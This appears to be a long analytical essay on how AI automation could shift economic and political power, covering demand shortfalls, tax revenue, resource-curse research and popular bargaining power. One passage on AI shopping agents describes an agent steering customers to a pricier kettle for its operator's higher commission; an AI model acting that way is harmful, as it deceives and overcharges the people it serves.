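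Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, accepts that the trap exists but disputes the finding that a basic income would not change what firms do. He argues that this finding follows from the model treating a basic income as a constant. In practice, he says, it would let laid-off workers retrain, start businesses or wait for a better job, and so recover more of their lost wages. Falk and Tsoukalas do warn that their result does not cover every design of basic income, but how much one would raise people's later earnings is an open question. Santens cites research on Alaska's yearly dividend to residents, which had no effect on overall employment and slightly increased part-time work. This suggests that people would still be willing to work, but it is weak evidence that they would find better-paid jobs.

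Santens also disagrees about what the harm is. He wants automation to go as fast as it safely can, and blames the rule that people need a job to have an income. The model partly supports him. If laid-off workers lost no income, l would be zero, and the five firms would automate 70% of their tasks, which would also be best for them jointly. But a universal payment would not bring l to zero by itself, because a worker who lost her job would still lose her whole wage. That would take something closer to full wage insurance.

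Writing from the left, Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, sees in the model Marx's idea that competition forces firms to damage the system they depend on. He considers a tax feeble compared with the problem. If competition makes every firm automate too fast, he argues, society should coordinate investment and decide publicly where to use AI. Ganz does not expect this to happen, partly because countries also fear falling behind one another. That fear is an obstacle to the tax as well.

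### When the people with money stop spending it

Imas worries about an economy-wide shortage of buyers. His model depends on the marginal propensity to consume, the fraction of extra income that a person spends. He sets it at 0.9 for workers and 0.2 for owners, who already have most of what they want.

Every dollar somebody spends becomes another person's income, and that person spends part of it in turn. If people spend 62 cents of each extra dollar, $38 of initial spending eventually supports $100 of output, because 38/(1 − 0.62) = 100. Imas starts from an economy like this, with a labour share of 0.60:

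0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62

38/(1 − 0.62) = 100

AI then cuts the labour share to 0.05 and prices by 30%. Cheaper goods raise initial spending only from 38 to 40, because people can have enough of most products, but much less of each dollar now gets spent again:

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.235

40/(1 − 0.235) ≈ 52

Output falls by almost half, although the economy could produce far more than before. For comparison, the labour share is still 45% in 2030 even in the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026).

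The size of the fall depends heavily on how much more people buy when prices drop. If initial spending doubled to about 76, output would stay at 100 even with a labour share of 5%. If it rose only to 40, output would fall once the labour share went below 57%, a drop of three percentage points. The US labour share has dropped by more than that since 2000, yet the economy has grown. The formula therefore leaves out something important, most likely investment.

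When owners save, interest rates normally fall until firms want to borrow the money to invest. Imas therefore adds investment to his model, starting at 15% of output. After the labour share collapses, investment would have to exceed half of output to keep everyone's savings in use. That would require very low interest rates, but rates can't go far below zero because people can hold cash instead. If rates can't fall far enough, firms that expect few customers stop investing, and output falls to about 37, lower than in the model without investment.

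*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) reaches a less gloomy result with a similar mechanism. In its model, automation leads to a slump with high unemployment if the central bank does nothing, but to a boom if the bank cuts interest rates enough to maintain full employment. In the boom, firms invest to use the new technology, and workers eventually consume more than before because output grows by more than their share of it shrinks.

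The central bank would face two problems. Firms want fewer workers after automating, so full employment requires lower real wages. Because employers rarely cut the wage on the payslip, prices have to rise instead, and the bank may have to tolerate inflation. Later, weak spending by workers could push the interest rate the economy needs below zero. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which would hold down costs and give workers more to spend. They stress that they are not predicting a slump.

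Imas doesn't expect the economy to shrink either. He thinks automation will be gradual and people will keep an advantage in work that needs physical presence, trust or a legally required human decision. He also sees little historical evidence of a limit to what people want. Earlier generations didn't miss air conditioning or video games before they existed, and rich owners may spend heavily on AI companions or life extension. Savings could finance the invention of such products. He expects governments to act before output starts falling, for instance through a public wealth fund. He concludes that weak demand could slow growth, but that the economy would shrink only if several extreme conditions held at once.

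In Imas's example the danger is that owners save too much, but too little saving could also shrink an economy. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and co-authors in which young people work and save for old age, and their savings fund the next generation's machines. Better software lasts longer, so after an initial boom, demand for programmers to write new code falls. Wages fall, the young save less, and the stock of machines shrinks. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then settles 4.2% below where it began, with wages down by a quarter. With a much higher saving rate, the same simulation leaves people permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, which leaves a lot of time to change course.

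Consumption can fall even when demand is not the main problem. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models an economy where automation raises productivity but also makes equipment wear out or go out of date faster and leaves more people in low-skilled work. In an unfavourable scenario, total wages and consumption fall. In the model, automation raises output and consumption when ownership is broad, productivity grows strongly and equipment stays useful for longer. A fall in labour's share of income would therefore be much less of a threat to a country where most people own company shares than to one where few do.

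None of this work makes a permanent shortage of buyers look likely. A slump during a fast transition is more plausible, and governments and central banks know roughly how to fight one. But if they ended the slump by encouraging owners to invest, most people would still have lost their importance as customers.

### Growth for other buyers

Economists sometimes compare spending to voting. Each purchase encourages firms to make more of what was bought, and together purchases determine much of what an economy produces. But consumers have this influence in proportion to the money they have to spend.

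Suppose a drug company can develop only one of two treatments (the figures are invented). A million people with arthritis would pay $200 each for the first, for a total of $200 million. A thousand wealthy people would pay $100,000 each for the second, which might add a few years to their lives, for a total of $100 million. The company chooses the arthritis treatment. If the arthritis patients lose their wages and can afford only $50 each, their treatment brings in $50 million and the company chooses the other one, even though there are just as many patients and they are as ill as before.

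Lower spending also weakens boycotts. If ordinary passengers buy 80% of an airline's tickets, a boycott by half of them costs it 40% of its sales. If they buy 20%, the same boycott costs it 10%.

Spending in the United States is already unequal. Moody's Analytics estimated in 2025 that the top tenth of earners accounted for about half of all consumer spending, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of household spending puts the share of the entire top fifth at only about two-fifths. The estimates differ so much partly because Moody's works out spending from data on income and wealth, while the survey relies on what households report, and such surveys tend to miss some of what very rich people buy. If the top tenth accounts for half of spending, the average person in it spends nine times as much as the average person outside it. If the true share is 30%, the ratio is a little under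 four.

The buyers need not be people. Firms could buy computing power to make more computing power, governments could buy autonomous weapons, and AI agents could trade with one another on behalf of the companies that run them. As evidence against a collapse in demand, Albrecht cites the hundreds of billions of dollars that the largest cloud companies are spending on data centres. This spending is also an early example of an economy growing by producing things that households do not buy, but it is still small next to consumer spending. US output was about $28 trillion a year by Albrecht's figure, and households buy roughly 70% of it, or nearly $20 trillion. Even $700 billion of investment in data centres would be less than 4% of household spending, so for now, firms that want to sell a lot still have to sell to people.

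### Cheap goods and expensive necessities

Ordinary people might not mind contributing less to what the economy produces if the things they want became cheap enough. But Imas points out that energy, land and raw materials would stay scarce, and households competing with AI companies for them could get poorer even as most prices fall.

Take a household with $2,000 a month that spends $1,000 on rent and energy and $1,000 on everything else. A richer household has $20,000, of which $2,000 goes on rent and energy. Suppose that rent and energy double in price and everything else halves. (These numbers are also invented.)

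| | Cost before | Cost after | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer household | $2,000 | $2,500 | −$500 |
| Richer household | $20,000 | $13,000 | $7,000 |

The poorer household can no longer afford what it used to buy, even though everything except rent and energy costs half as much. The two households' old purchases would now cost a total of $15,500 instead of $22,000, so a price index based on their combined spending would fall by about 30%. Consumer price indices usually work this way, giving more weight to households that spend more. An official report could therefore show falling prices and rising output in a month when many people could not pay for heating.

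Whether this happens depends on how easily supply can grow. High electricity prices encourage companies to build power stations, and AI may help design better ones. Land is harder to add, but people who no longer commute could move to places where it is cheap, though they would have to leave family and friends. People who rent and live on a fixed payment are most at risk, especially if demand from AI grows faster than builders and power companies can respond. A homeowner with solar panels would be much safer on the same income.

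### When an AI agent does the shopping

People are also beginning to let AI choose what they buy. Some will do this because the AI chooses better than they would. Others will accept a slightly worse choice to avoid spending an evening comparing insurance policies.

In Naked Capitalism's *OpenAI Slipped Shopping Into 800 Million ChatGPT Users’ Chats* (2025), Yuanyuan Cui and Patrick van Esch worry that shopping through AI assistants could narrow consumers' choices. A shopper who searches online sees many products, but an assistant might show her only three, and she could miss the businesses it leaves out entirely. One-tap payment also removes the pause in which she might have compared prices. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by September 2025, and major retailers began using OpenAI's system for purchases through AI agents within days of its launch.

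Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, is more optimistic. Firms have long known more than their customers about prices, contracts and product quality, and he argues that AI can correct this by spreading knowledge cheaply and fairly equally. For example, an agent could read every clause of a phone contract or notice that a "discounted" price was the normal price last month. But Page says the agent must serve the individual's interests, which he thinks requires competition, transparency and limits on AI companies' power to tilt what their systems tell people.

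Whether a shopping agent serves the customer depends largely on who pays for it. Suppose two equally good kettles cost $40 and $45, and the company that runs the agent earns a 1% commission on the first and 10% on the second. The company makes 40 cents if the customer buys the cheaper kettle and $4.50 if she buys the more expensive one. Customers have less reason to worry if they subscribe to an agent that takes no commission, but people with little money are the most likely to choose a free service.

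Even an honest agent can only help people make better use of the money they have. If it saves a household 10% on $2,000 of monthly spending, the household gains $200 a month, which does not replace a salary. Agents could give consumers more leverage by acting together. A retailer can ignore one dissatisfied customer, but not an assistant that moves ten million customers to a competitor overnight. But this leverage belongs to the company that runs the assistant unless customers can tell the assistant when to switch them.

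## Whether a state that lives on AI revenue still answers to its citizens

Governments also depend on taxes on people's wages. If wages shrink, so will that revenue, and finance ministries will look to the profits of companies that own or use AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government funded this way would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Their worry draws on research into how European taxpayers won a say in government and how oil money changed the countries that found oil.

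### Taxes in exchange for a say

Taxing people who don't want to pay is expensive. A ruler has to find out what they own, hire collectors and send soldiers when a town refuses. Charles Tilly argued that European rulers, who constantly needed money for wars, often did better by bargaining, and granted rights in return for revenue. Margaret Levi argued that taxpayers pay more willingly when they trust the ruler to keep promises and believe their neighbours are paying too. She called this "quasi-voluntary" because the state can still punish anyone who refuses.

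Suppose a king needs $100 million a year (the figures are invented). Collecting it by force costs him $40 million, and collecting it with consent costs $5 million. Consent therefore saves him $35 million a year, and he comes out ahead if he spends less than that on the courts and roads his taxpayers want in return. Then he finds oil that brings in $90 million a year. He now needs only $10 million in tax, and at the same rates consent saves him only $3.5 million.

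Charles I of England dismissed Parliament in 1629 and governed without it for eleven years, living on customs duties and on levies that Parliament had not approved, such as "ship money" for the navy. This revenue was enough in peacetime. Then Scotland rebelled, many taxpayers stopped paying ship money, and in 1640 Charles had to recall Parliament to pay for an army. Within a year Parliament had made him abolish ship money and accept a law requiring it to meet at least every three years. This bargain did not prevent civil war, and it was made with landowners and merchants, since most people had no vote.

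Taxpayers can lose their influence over the state. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) cites research by Jill Crystal, who found that the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to their merchants after the discovery of oil. Laurie Brand found the reverse in Jordan, where pressure for political representation grew as foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s.

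John Waterbury, however, saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand a say in how rulers spent the money. Heavy taxes caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but the revolts did not turn into pressure for democracy. Perhaps taxpayers also need something like a parliament to bargain through.

### From oil money to AI money

The economist Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in 1970, using it for a state that receives substantial rents from foreigners. Rent means income beyond what it costs to supply something, so a barrel of oil that costs $10 to produce and sells for $70 yields $60 of rent. Hazem Beblawi later added that the rent must go directly to the state and that only a few people produce it, while the rest share it out or spend it. Giacomo Luciani argued that a government with enough oil money can tax its people lightly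 or not at all, and that they are then less likely to demand that it answer to them.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They begin with the premise that states and companies look after people because people bring in money and because they can affect who holds power, by voting or by threatening revolt.

Their second premise is that AI will do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, so schooling will no longer raise tax revenue. They also expect a few companies to control AI, because building it takes a lot of capital. Governments could then get most of their revenue by taxing those companies. Drago and Laine conclude that governments would stop investing in people. A country that taxed its AI companies to pay everybody a basic income might fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI.

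They think this would be worse than the oil curse. Oil states still need people to run ministries and serve in the army, and since oil runs out, their rulers have some reason to develop other industries. Neither would be true of a state with advanced AI and robots.

The premises support a narrower conclusion than the one Drago and Laine draw. If people bring in no money, the government loses one of its two reasons to care about them, but it still has the other if they can vote it out. Drago and Laine accept this, and think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse.

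Even autocrats with similar oil income have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had a little over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference largely to how much the rulers feared revolt. Living on rents apparently allows rulers to neglect their people but doesn't determine whether they do.

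### How much government revenue comes from wages

Most U.S. federal revenue comes from taxes on wages. Employers withheld $3,509 billion in income and payroll taxes in the 2025 fiscal year, or 67% of all federal receipts, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Budget Summary with Adjusted Differences Report* (2025). The true share is somewhat lower because the government later refunded $327 billion to individuals, but even if every refund went to wage earners, wages supplied 61% of receipts.

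The share of federal receipts that comes from withheld taxes has not started to fall. It was 69% in the first eight months of fiscal 2026, while taxes on company profits made up 6%, based on estimates in the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026). Corporate tax receipts fell from a year earlier, during an AI investment boom. A 2025 law probably explains part of the drop. It lets firms deduct the full cost of new equipment at once, so for now building data centres reduces the tax they pay.

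Saudi Arabia is close to the other extreme. By Drago and Laine's figures, oil supplies about 75% of its government's revenue, and the kingdom charges no income tax on salaries. They suggest watching for rich countries' revenue to start looking more like this. In 2022, corporate taxes averaged 11.5% of revenue across the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

A rough calculation shows how far the American tax mix might move. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) put the 2025 deficit of $1,775 billion at 5.9% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $30 trillion. If workers receive 57% of that, the withheld taxes come to about 20.5% of their income. All other income, including profits, dividends and the earnings of the self-employed, is taxed at an average of only about 10%, partly because the tax system leaves out much of it, such as gains on unsold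 shares. Suppose the labour share halves to 28.5%, while GDP and both average tax rates stay the same.

| Source of federal revenue | Fiscal 2025 | Labour share halved |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $3,509bn (67%) | $1,755bn (41%) |
| Profits and other income | $1,283bn (25%) | $2,133bn (49%) |
| Customs, excise and the rest | $443bn (8%) | $443bn (10%) |
| Total | $5,235bn | $4,331bn |

Revenue would fall by 17%, or about $900 billion a year. The government would struggle to borrow that much more, since its deficit was already $1.99 trillion in fiscal 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion*, 2026).

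The table subtracts all refunds from the tax on other income. Subtracting them from the tax on wages instead would make the fall in revenue 10%. If companies kept all their extra profit and paid only corporate tax on it, the fall would be 28%. The calculation also assumes that some people lose their jobs and the rest keep theirs at full pay. If everybody's pay halved instead, many people would drop into lower tax bands and revenue would fall further.

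Economic growth could make up for the lost revenue. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) simulated a sudden fall in the labour share from 57% to about 52%. It found that revenue would drop below the previous year's level only if the labour share fell that much in a single year, and that growth would restore revenue the year after. In the table's example, the economy would have to grow by 21% to return revenue to its starting level. If AI speeds up growth, that might take only a few years.

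ITIF is probably right that AI won't leave the government without revenue, but citizens' leverage depends on where that revenue comes from. In the example, wages still supply two-fifths of revenue after the labour share has halved to 28.5%, so most of the fiscal bargain would survive for a long time. That labour share is also far below the 45% in the extreme scenario for 2030 that Korinek, Jones and colleagues describe.

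Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that as the labour share shrinks further, the most a government can raise by taxing work falls towards zero as a share of output. They suggest relying mainly on consumption taxes while people are still the main buyers, and taxing AI systems' capital directly if those systems later absorb most of the economy's resources.

A consumption tax would keep everybody paying tax, but it might add little to their leverage over the state. Suppose a woman without a job receives $2,000 a month from the state and pays $300 of it back in sales tax. If she stopped spending, the state would lose $300 in tax, but it could recover that by cutting her benefit. She has leverage as a taxpayer only if the money she spends comes from somewhere the state does not control, such as a job or her own savings.

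### What oil did to democracy

Ross used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997 to test whether oil makes countries less democratic. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its fuel exports as a share of GDP. He asked whether these exports helped predict the score five years later, after allowing for average income, the Muslim share of the population, whether the country was part of the rich industrial world, its earlier score and the year.

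A country as dependent on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower on democracy because of its oil. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the rentier theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private growers.

The effect was much weaker in richer countries. Ross considers a country of 20 million people that finds an oilfield producing $10 billion a year. If average income is $800 a year, the country's democracy score falls by 0.93 points within five years. If it is $8,000, the score falls by 0.16 points, partly because the oil also makes people richer and richer countries tend to be more democratic.

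Ross also tested whether taxes explain oil's effect on democracy. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales were more democratic a year later, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. So taxation might account for some of oil's effect, though most of it must come from elsewhere, such as spending on patronage. The connection between taxes and democracy also disappeared when Ross allowed two or three years between the taxes and the democracy score. His measure counts taxes on company profits together with taxes on wages, so a state that lived on taxing AI companies would count as a normal taxing state, and we can't tell from his result whether democracy depends on taxing people in particular.

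Ross also reports in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time. Differences between countries that have nothing to do with oil, such as their colonial history, could therefore explain some of his main result.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this objection in 2011. They compiled data going back to 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as their own resource income rose. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight did. In 19, democracy and resource income rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. A statistical analysis of 163 countries also did not find that resource income made countries less democratic.

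Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied to Haber and Menaldo in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), which reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. There was no strong evidence of a curse up to the 1970s, but there was from about 1980. Oil countries did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, as Haber and Menaldo had found, but other countries did so much faster. After 1980, countries without significant oil moved to democracy at more than twice the rate of oil producers, whereas the rates had been almost identical before then.

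Andersen and Ross suspect that the change came from a shift in who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the rents from oil produced outside the West. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept new terms. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that the government share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. On their account, autocrats who now had this money could survive the democratic change that removed many others from power in the 1980s and 1990s. They admit that they cannot prove this, because the records of nationalisation are too unreliable.

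The size of the effect also depends on the date they choose for the change. A rise in oil income of about $2,600 per person (one standard deviation in their data) lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if they date the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they date it to 1984. Either way, oil explains only a small part of why some countries are more democratic than others. In Latin America the pattern may be the reverse. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that dictatorships there were more likely to become democratic if they had oil.

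*Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) helps explain the mixed results by separating democracies from autocracies. It finds that windfalls have no effect on the political system in democracies but make autocracies more autocratic. Overall, the research gives fairly good evidence that oil money helps autocrats stay in power, but much weaker evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies.

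### Norway had democracy first

Norway is the obvious reason for hope. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that when Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and a watchful press. Its government put oil money into a public wealth fund that is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each resident. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

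On this evidence, established democracies have good odds of staying democratic if AI money reaches them while their institutions still work. Countries that are autocratic when the money arrives may stay that way for a long time. A democracy that is already weakening has a reason to repair its courts and elections before the money arrives, because repairs could be much harder afterward.

Norway also made its rules early, passing the law that created its oil fund in 1990, six years before the government had a surplus to put into it. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) similarly argues that tax authorities should already be collecting information on what companies earn from AI within a country and what they pay abroad for computing and the use of models, before the profits become hard to trace.

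But Norway has never been through what Drago and Laine describe. Oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue, and the government still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, drill and defend the country. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall while it depends on its citizens, but nobody knows whether it would do as well if it stopped depending on them.

### Where AI money differs from oil money

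Governments could take over the oil industry in the 1970s because oilfields can't be moved. A data centre can't easily be moved either, but its owner can run the same AI model in another country and build the next data centre there. Profits are even easier to move, because a company's subsidiary in a low-tax country can own the model and charge the local branch a high fee to use it. Oil companies used the same kind of internal pricing to keep rents away from producing countries.

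The number of companies selling good AI matters just as much. Suppose a firm replaces an accountant who earned $60,000 and paid $15,000 in tax. If many AI companies compete for the firm's business, the replacement might cost $10,000. The firm makes $50,000 more profit, and at a tax rate of 25% the government collects $12,500, nearly as much as before. If a single foreign company sells the only suitable AI, it can charge $55,000. The firm makes $5,000 more profit, and the government collects $1,250.

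Competition among AI companies would spread AI profits across thousands of ordinary firms or lower prices for customers. The state would still depend less on workers, but it would not depend on any one company. Countries without AI companies of their own have the most to lose from a monopoly, since they would lose tax revenue from wages and could not easily tax the foreign company whose AI replaced their workers.

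Private ownership also changes the analogy. In Beblawi's definition, the rent goes directly to the state, but AI companies' income goes to their shareholders, and a government gets only what it can tax. AI today looks more like oil before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept most of the rents. Andersen and Ross find no strong sign of a resource curse in that period. A government in this position could come to depend on a few companies, and would be unlikely to become independent of everybody as an oil monarchy can.

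If three companies of equal size supplied half of a government's revenue, each would supply a sixth of the total. Millions of taxpayers can hardly coordinate a threat to leave, but a company's board can decide at one meeting to build elsewhere. The companies could use that threat to bargain over tax rates, safety rules or who gets to regulate them. This would fit Tilly's theory that rulers give influence to whoever pays them, as they did with landowners and merchants in 1640.

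A government could end its dependence on AI companies by nationalising them, at least if they were within its borders. But it would then receive the AI revenue directly and not need its citizens' taxes either, which would put it much closer to the position of the oil states after the 1970s. Public ownership is safer where voters and courts can already control how the government uses the money, as they could in Norway.

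### Voters who pay little tax

Elected governments already spend heavily on people who pay them little. Social Security and Medicare, which mostly serve retired people, took 37% of US federal spending in the first ten months of fiscal 2026 (U.S. Treasury, *Monthly Treasury Statement*, 2026). Governments also pay for the care of severely disabled children who will never have a job. If politicians cared only about revenue, they would cut this spending first, but they are usually afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers.

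Defenders of the fiscal theory can reply that much of this spending is tied to past, present or future work. Pensioners paid into the system for decades, payroll taxes provide much of the money, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. Children's schooling produces future taxpayers. Someone who has never had a job and never will fits none of these descriptions, and governments tend to treat unemployed people of working age much less generously than pensioners.

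The reply explains why pensions are so safe, but not why governments care for people who will never be able to work. Votes, law and ordinary sympathy are clearly part of the reason. No country has yet had an electorate in which almost everybody lives on public money supplied by a few companies. Such voters would be a huge majority, with far more electoral power than pensioners have now. But today's voters also provide most of the revenue, so a government that wants to spend more on them can ask them to pay for it. If it had to ask a few companies instead, they could refuse and threaten to build their next data centres abroad.

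## Strikes, soldiers and revolt as sources of bargaining power

An AI company can put pressure on a government by threatening to build its next data centre abroad. Ordinary people cannot make that threat, but together they can strike, refuse orders or protest in large numbers until the government gives way. AI could weaken each of these powers, though not all at the same time.

### What AI would have to replace

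A strike hurts an employer by stopping production, so it works best where a few workers can stop a lot of it. Suppose a port earns $10 million a day and employs 1,000 people. A strike by all of them costs the port $10,000 a day per striker. If AI takes over 950 of the jobs but the port still cannot run without the other 50 workers, a strike by those 50 costs the same $10 million a day, or $200,000 per striker. Each of them has twenty times as much leverage as before, while the 950 who were replaced have none. To end the power to strike, AI would have to do every job that can bring the port to a halt. Long before then, though, the owner could afford to double the wages of the last 50 and ignore everybody else. Von Knebel points out in *When We Are No Longer Needed* (2025) that new technology has sometimes increased workers' bargaining power.

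Rulers also depend on soldiers and officials. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but officers of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI could make such refusals harmless to a ruler by replacing only part of an army. Suppose a ruler needs 50,000 soldiers to hold the capital and has 60,000. He fails if more than one in six refuse. If machines can do the work of 40,000, he needs only 10,000 soldiers, and he fails only if more than five in six refuse. Officials who issue permits, trace taxpayers and keep records may lose their bargaining power sooner than soldiers do, because AI is better at desk work than at physical work.

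Crowds can make a country ungovernable by blocking roads and public buildings until the police and army either clear them or change sides. To take this power away, AI would have to clear the crowds while keeping the economy running. Shutting down the capital would do less damage to an economy that ran on guarded data centres and automated ports.

The power to withhold cooperation could also pass from ordinary people to AI companies. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), Carvalho warns that if a few companies supplied much of a country's labour, they could cut off service, which would be equivalent to a national strike. He thinks this danger would largely disappear if advanced AI became cheap enough for anyone to run.

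### When a revolt is worth the damage

Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) that a ruling elite gives the vote to people who will use it to tax the elite because the elite fears revolution more than taxation.

In the simplest version of their model, the elite makes up a fraction δ of the population and receives a fraction θ of all income. If average income is ȳ, each ordinary citizen receives

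(1 − θ)ȳ / (1 − δ)

A revolt destroys a fraction μ of the economy, and the citizens divide what remains. Each then receives

(1 − μ)ȳ / (1 − δ)

The citizens gain from a revolt if the second amount is larger than the first. This happens when θ > μ, meaning that the elite's share of income is greater than the share of output the revolt would destroy.

| | Less unequal country | More unequal country |
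|---|---|---|
| Elite's share of income (θ) | 45% | 80% |
| Share of output a revolt destroys (μ) | 40% | 90% |
| Citizens' total income now, out of 100 | 55 | 20 |
| Citizens' total income after a revolt | 60 | 10 |
| Does revolt pay? | Yes | No |

In the less unequal country, the elite has to give up at least 5 of its 45 to prevent a revolt, assuming taxation causes no waste. In the more unequal country, the elite can keep everything, although the citizens are much poorer. In an earlier paper, Acemoglu and Robinson similarly find that countries with middling inequality redistribute more than very equal or very unequal ones.

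A transfer of 5 may not keep the peace, because the elite can take the money back once protesters tire and go home. The citizens know this, so they may reject the offer and revolt while they can. The elite can instead use force, or it can extend the vote, which gives citizens a continuing say over taxes and is much harder to reverse. If democracy would cost the elite 12 of its 45 and putting down the protests would cost it 20, it would extend the vote. If surveillance and police robots reduced the cost of repression to 3, it would choose repression.

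A successful revolt helps all citizens, but only those who take part risk prison or death, so each has a reason to stay at home. Acemoglu and Robinson discuss how rebel movements have dealt with this problem. In Vietnam, for example, the communist Viet Minh gave land to peasants who cooperated, although communist doctrine favoured collective farms. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, objects that Acemoglu and Robinson still infer what a group will do from what would benefit it. The criticism is partly fair, because after discussing the problem Acemoglu and Robinson set it aside and treat it as part of μ, so that a population that finds it harder to organise has a higher μ. The condition θ > μ is therefore better at showing when people have a reason to revolt than at predicting when they will.

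AI could change both sides of the condition. A falling labour share would probably raise θ, which by itself makes revolt more attractive. The effect on μ depends partly on whether citizens could run the economy after a revolt. If the owners of AI could disable their systems remotely or run them from another country, citizens might gain almost nothing by revolting. But if citizens could capture the data centres in working order, they might find an automated economy easier to take over than one that depends on managers and engineers who can flee.

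AI is already making it harder to organise. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the purchases reduced it. China also exports this technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

### What three writers expect from full automation

*Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) draws on Acemoglu and Robinson's account, in which factory owners had more reason than landowners to accept democracy. A car factory is harder to divide among the poor than an estate, so its owner had less to fear from voters. He also benefited from schools that trained his workers. Meanwhile, people who had moved to cities could gather more easily, and governments needed them for large armies.

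Garfinkel expects full automation to reverse much of this. Strikes and resistance to conscription would no longer work, and machines could suppress protests. The elite would also have more to lose from democracy, because people living on welfare might demand far more redistribution, and taking money from the owners of machines would do less damage to production. He compares the present, between industrialisation and full automation, to a valley where democracy happens to grow well.

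He originally gave an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live under proper democracy in a thousand years than do today. He later lowered this to 65% and described the number as mostly made up. He assumes that at least a million people will still exist then and largely govern themselves. His main reason is that democracy was very rare for about 5,000 years after the first states appeared and has been common for only about 200. The argument looks weaker if one also counts the much longer period before states, when many people probably lived in fairly equal bands that made decisions together. Neither count is much evidence about the next few decades.

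Garfinkel also sees ways automation could help democracy. Very rich owners might mind redistribution less. Automated vote counting and law enforcement could make elections harder to corrupt, though the same tools could also make a dictatorship harder to remove.

Carvalho describes a much harsher outcome, which he presents as unlikely but catastrophic. Rich and poor have always depended on each other to some extent. Even a feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food, a clerk to keep his accounts and a marshal to keep order, and he had customary obligations to them in return. A family that owned enough robots could do without them all. It might grow its own food and convert its car factory to make household robots, leaving the state no wages or sales to tax. Carvalho sees no reason for such an elite to pay for a universal basic income, and he doubts that the rich would stay sympathetic once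 they no longer dealt with anyone else in daily life.

Rich people also fear their own rulers, so the elite does not have a single interest, as this argument assumes. Garfinkel mentions a theory by Ben Ansell and David Samuels in which people with money but little political power support democracy to protect their property from the government. AI would not remove that motive. Shareholders in an AI company might have good reason to want independent courts and an elected parliament, though they would have less reason to want high taxes or a vote for everyone.

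*Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026), a paper for the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, reviews research on why democracies arose and lasted. Von Knebel attributes their rise mainly to growth that reduced inequality, governments' need for mass armies, and employers' need for educated workers. He attributes their survival partly to good economic results, success in war, and the ability to use information that no central planner could collect. He cites a study in which countries' GDP per person rose by about 20% after they became democracies. He thinks AI could weaken all of these advantages. For example, a dictator with advanced AI might manage an economy using far more information than Soviet planners could handle. He is most worried about rising inequality and the automation of work, followed by the automation of armies. He warns that modern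 democracy is so recent that much of the research rests on small samples.

### Did unrest win people the vote?

In 1830 farm labourers across southern England smashed threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck used these Swing riots to test whether unrest changes the minds of people who already have power. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the totals with the results of the 1831 election, when few men could vote. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of parliamentary reform. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act the following year. The prime minister, Earl Grey, reportedly said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

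This is good evidence that fear of disorder can lead voters and politicians to share power. But the act gave the vote mostly to middle-class men and left out the labourers who had rioted.

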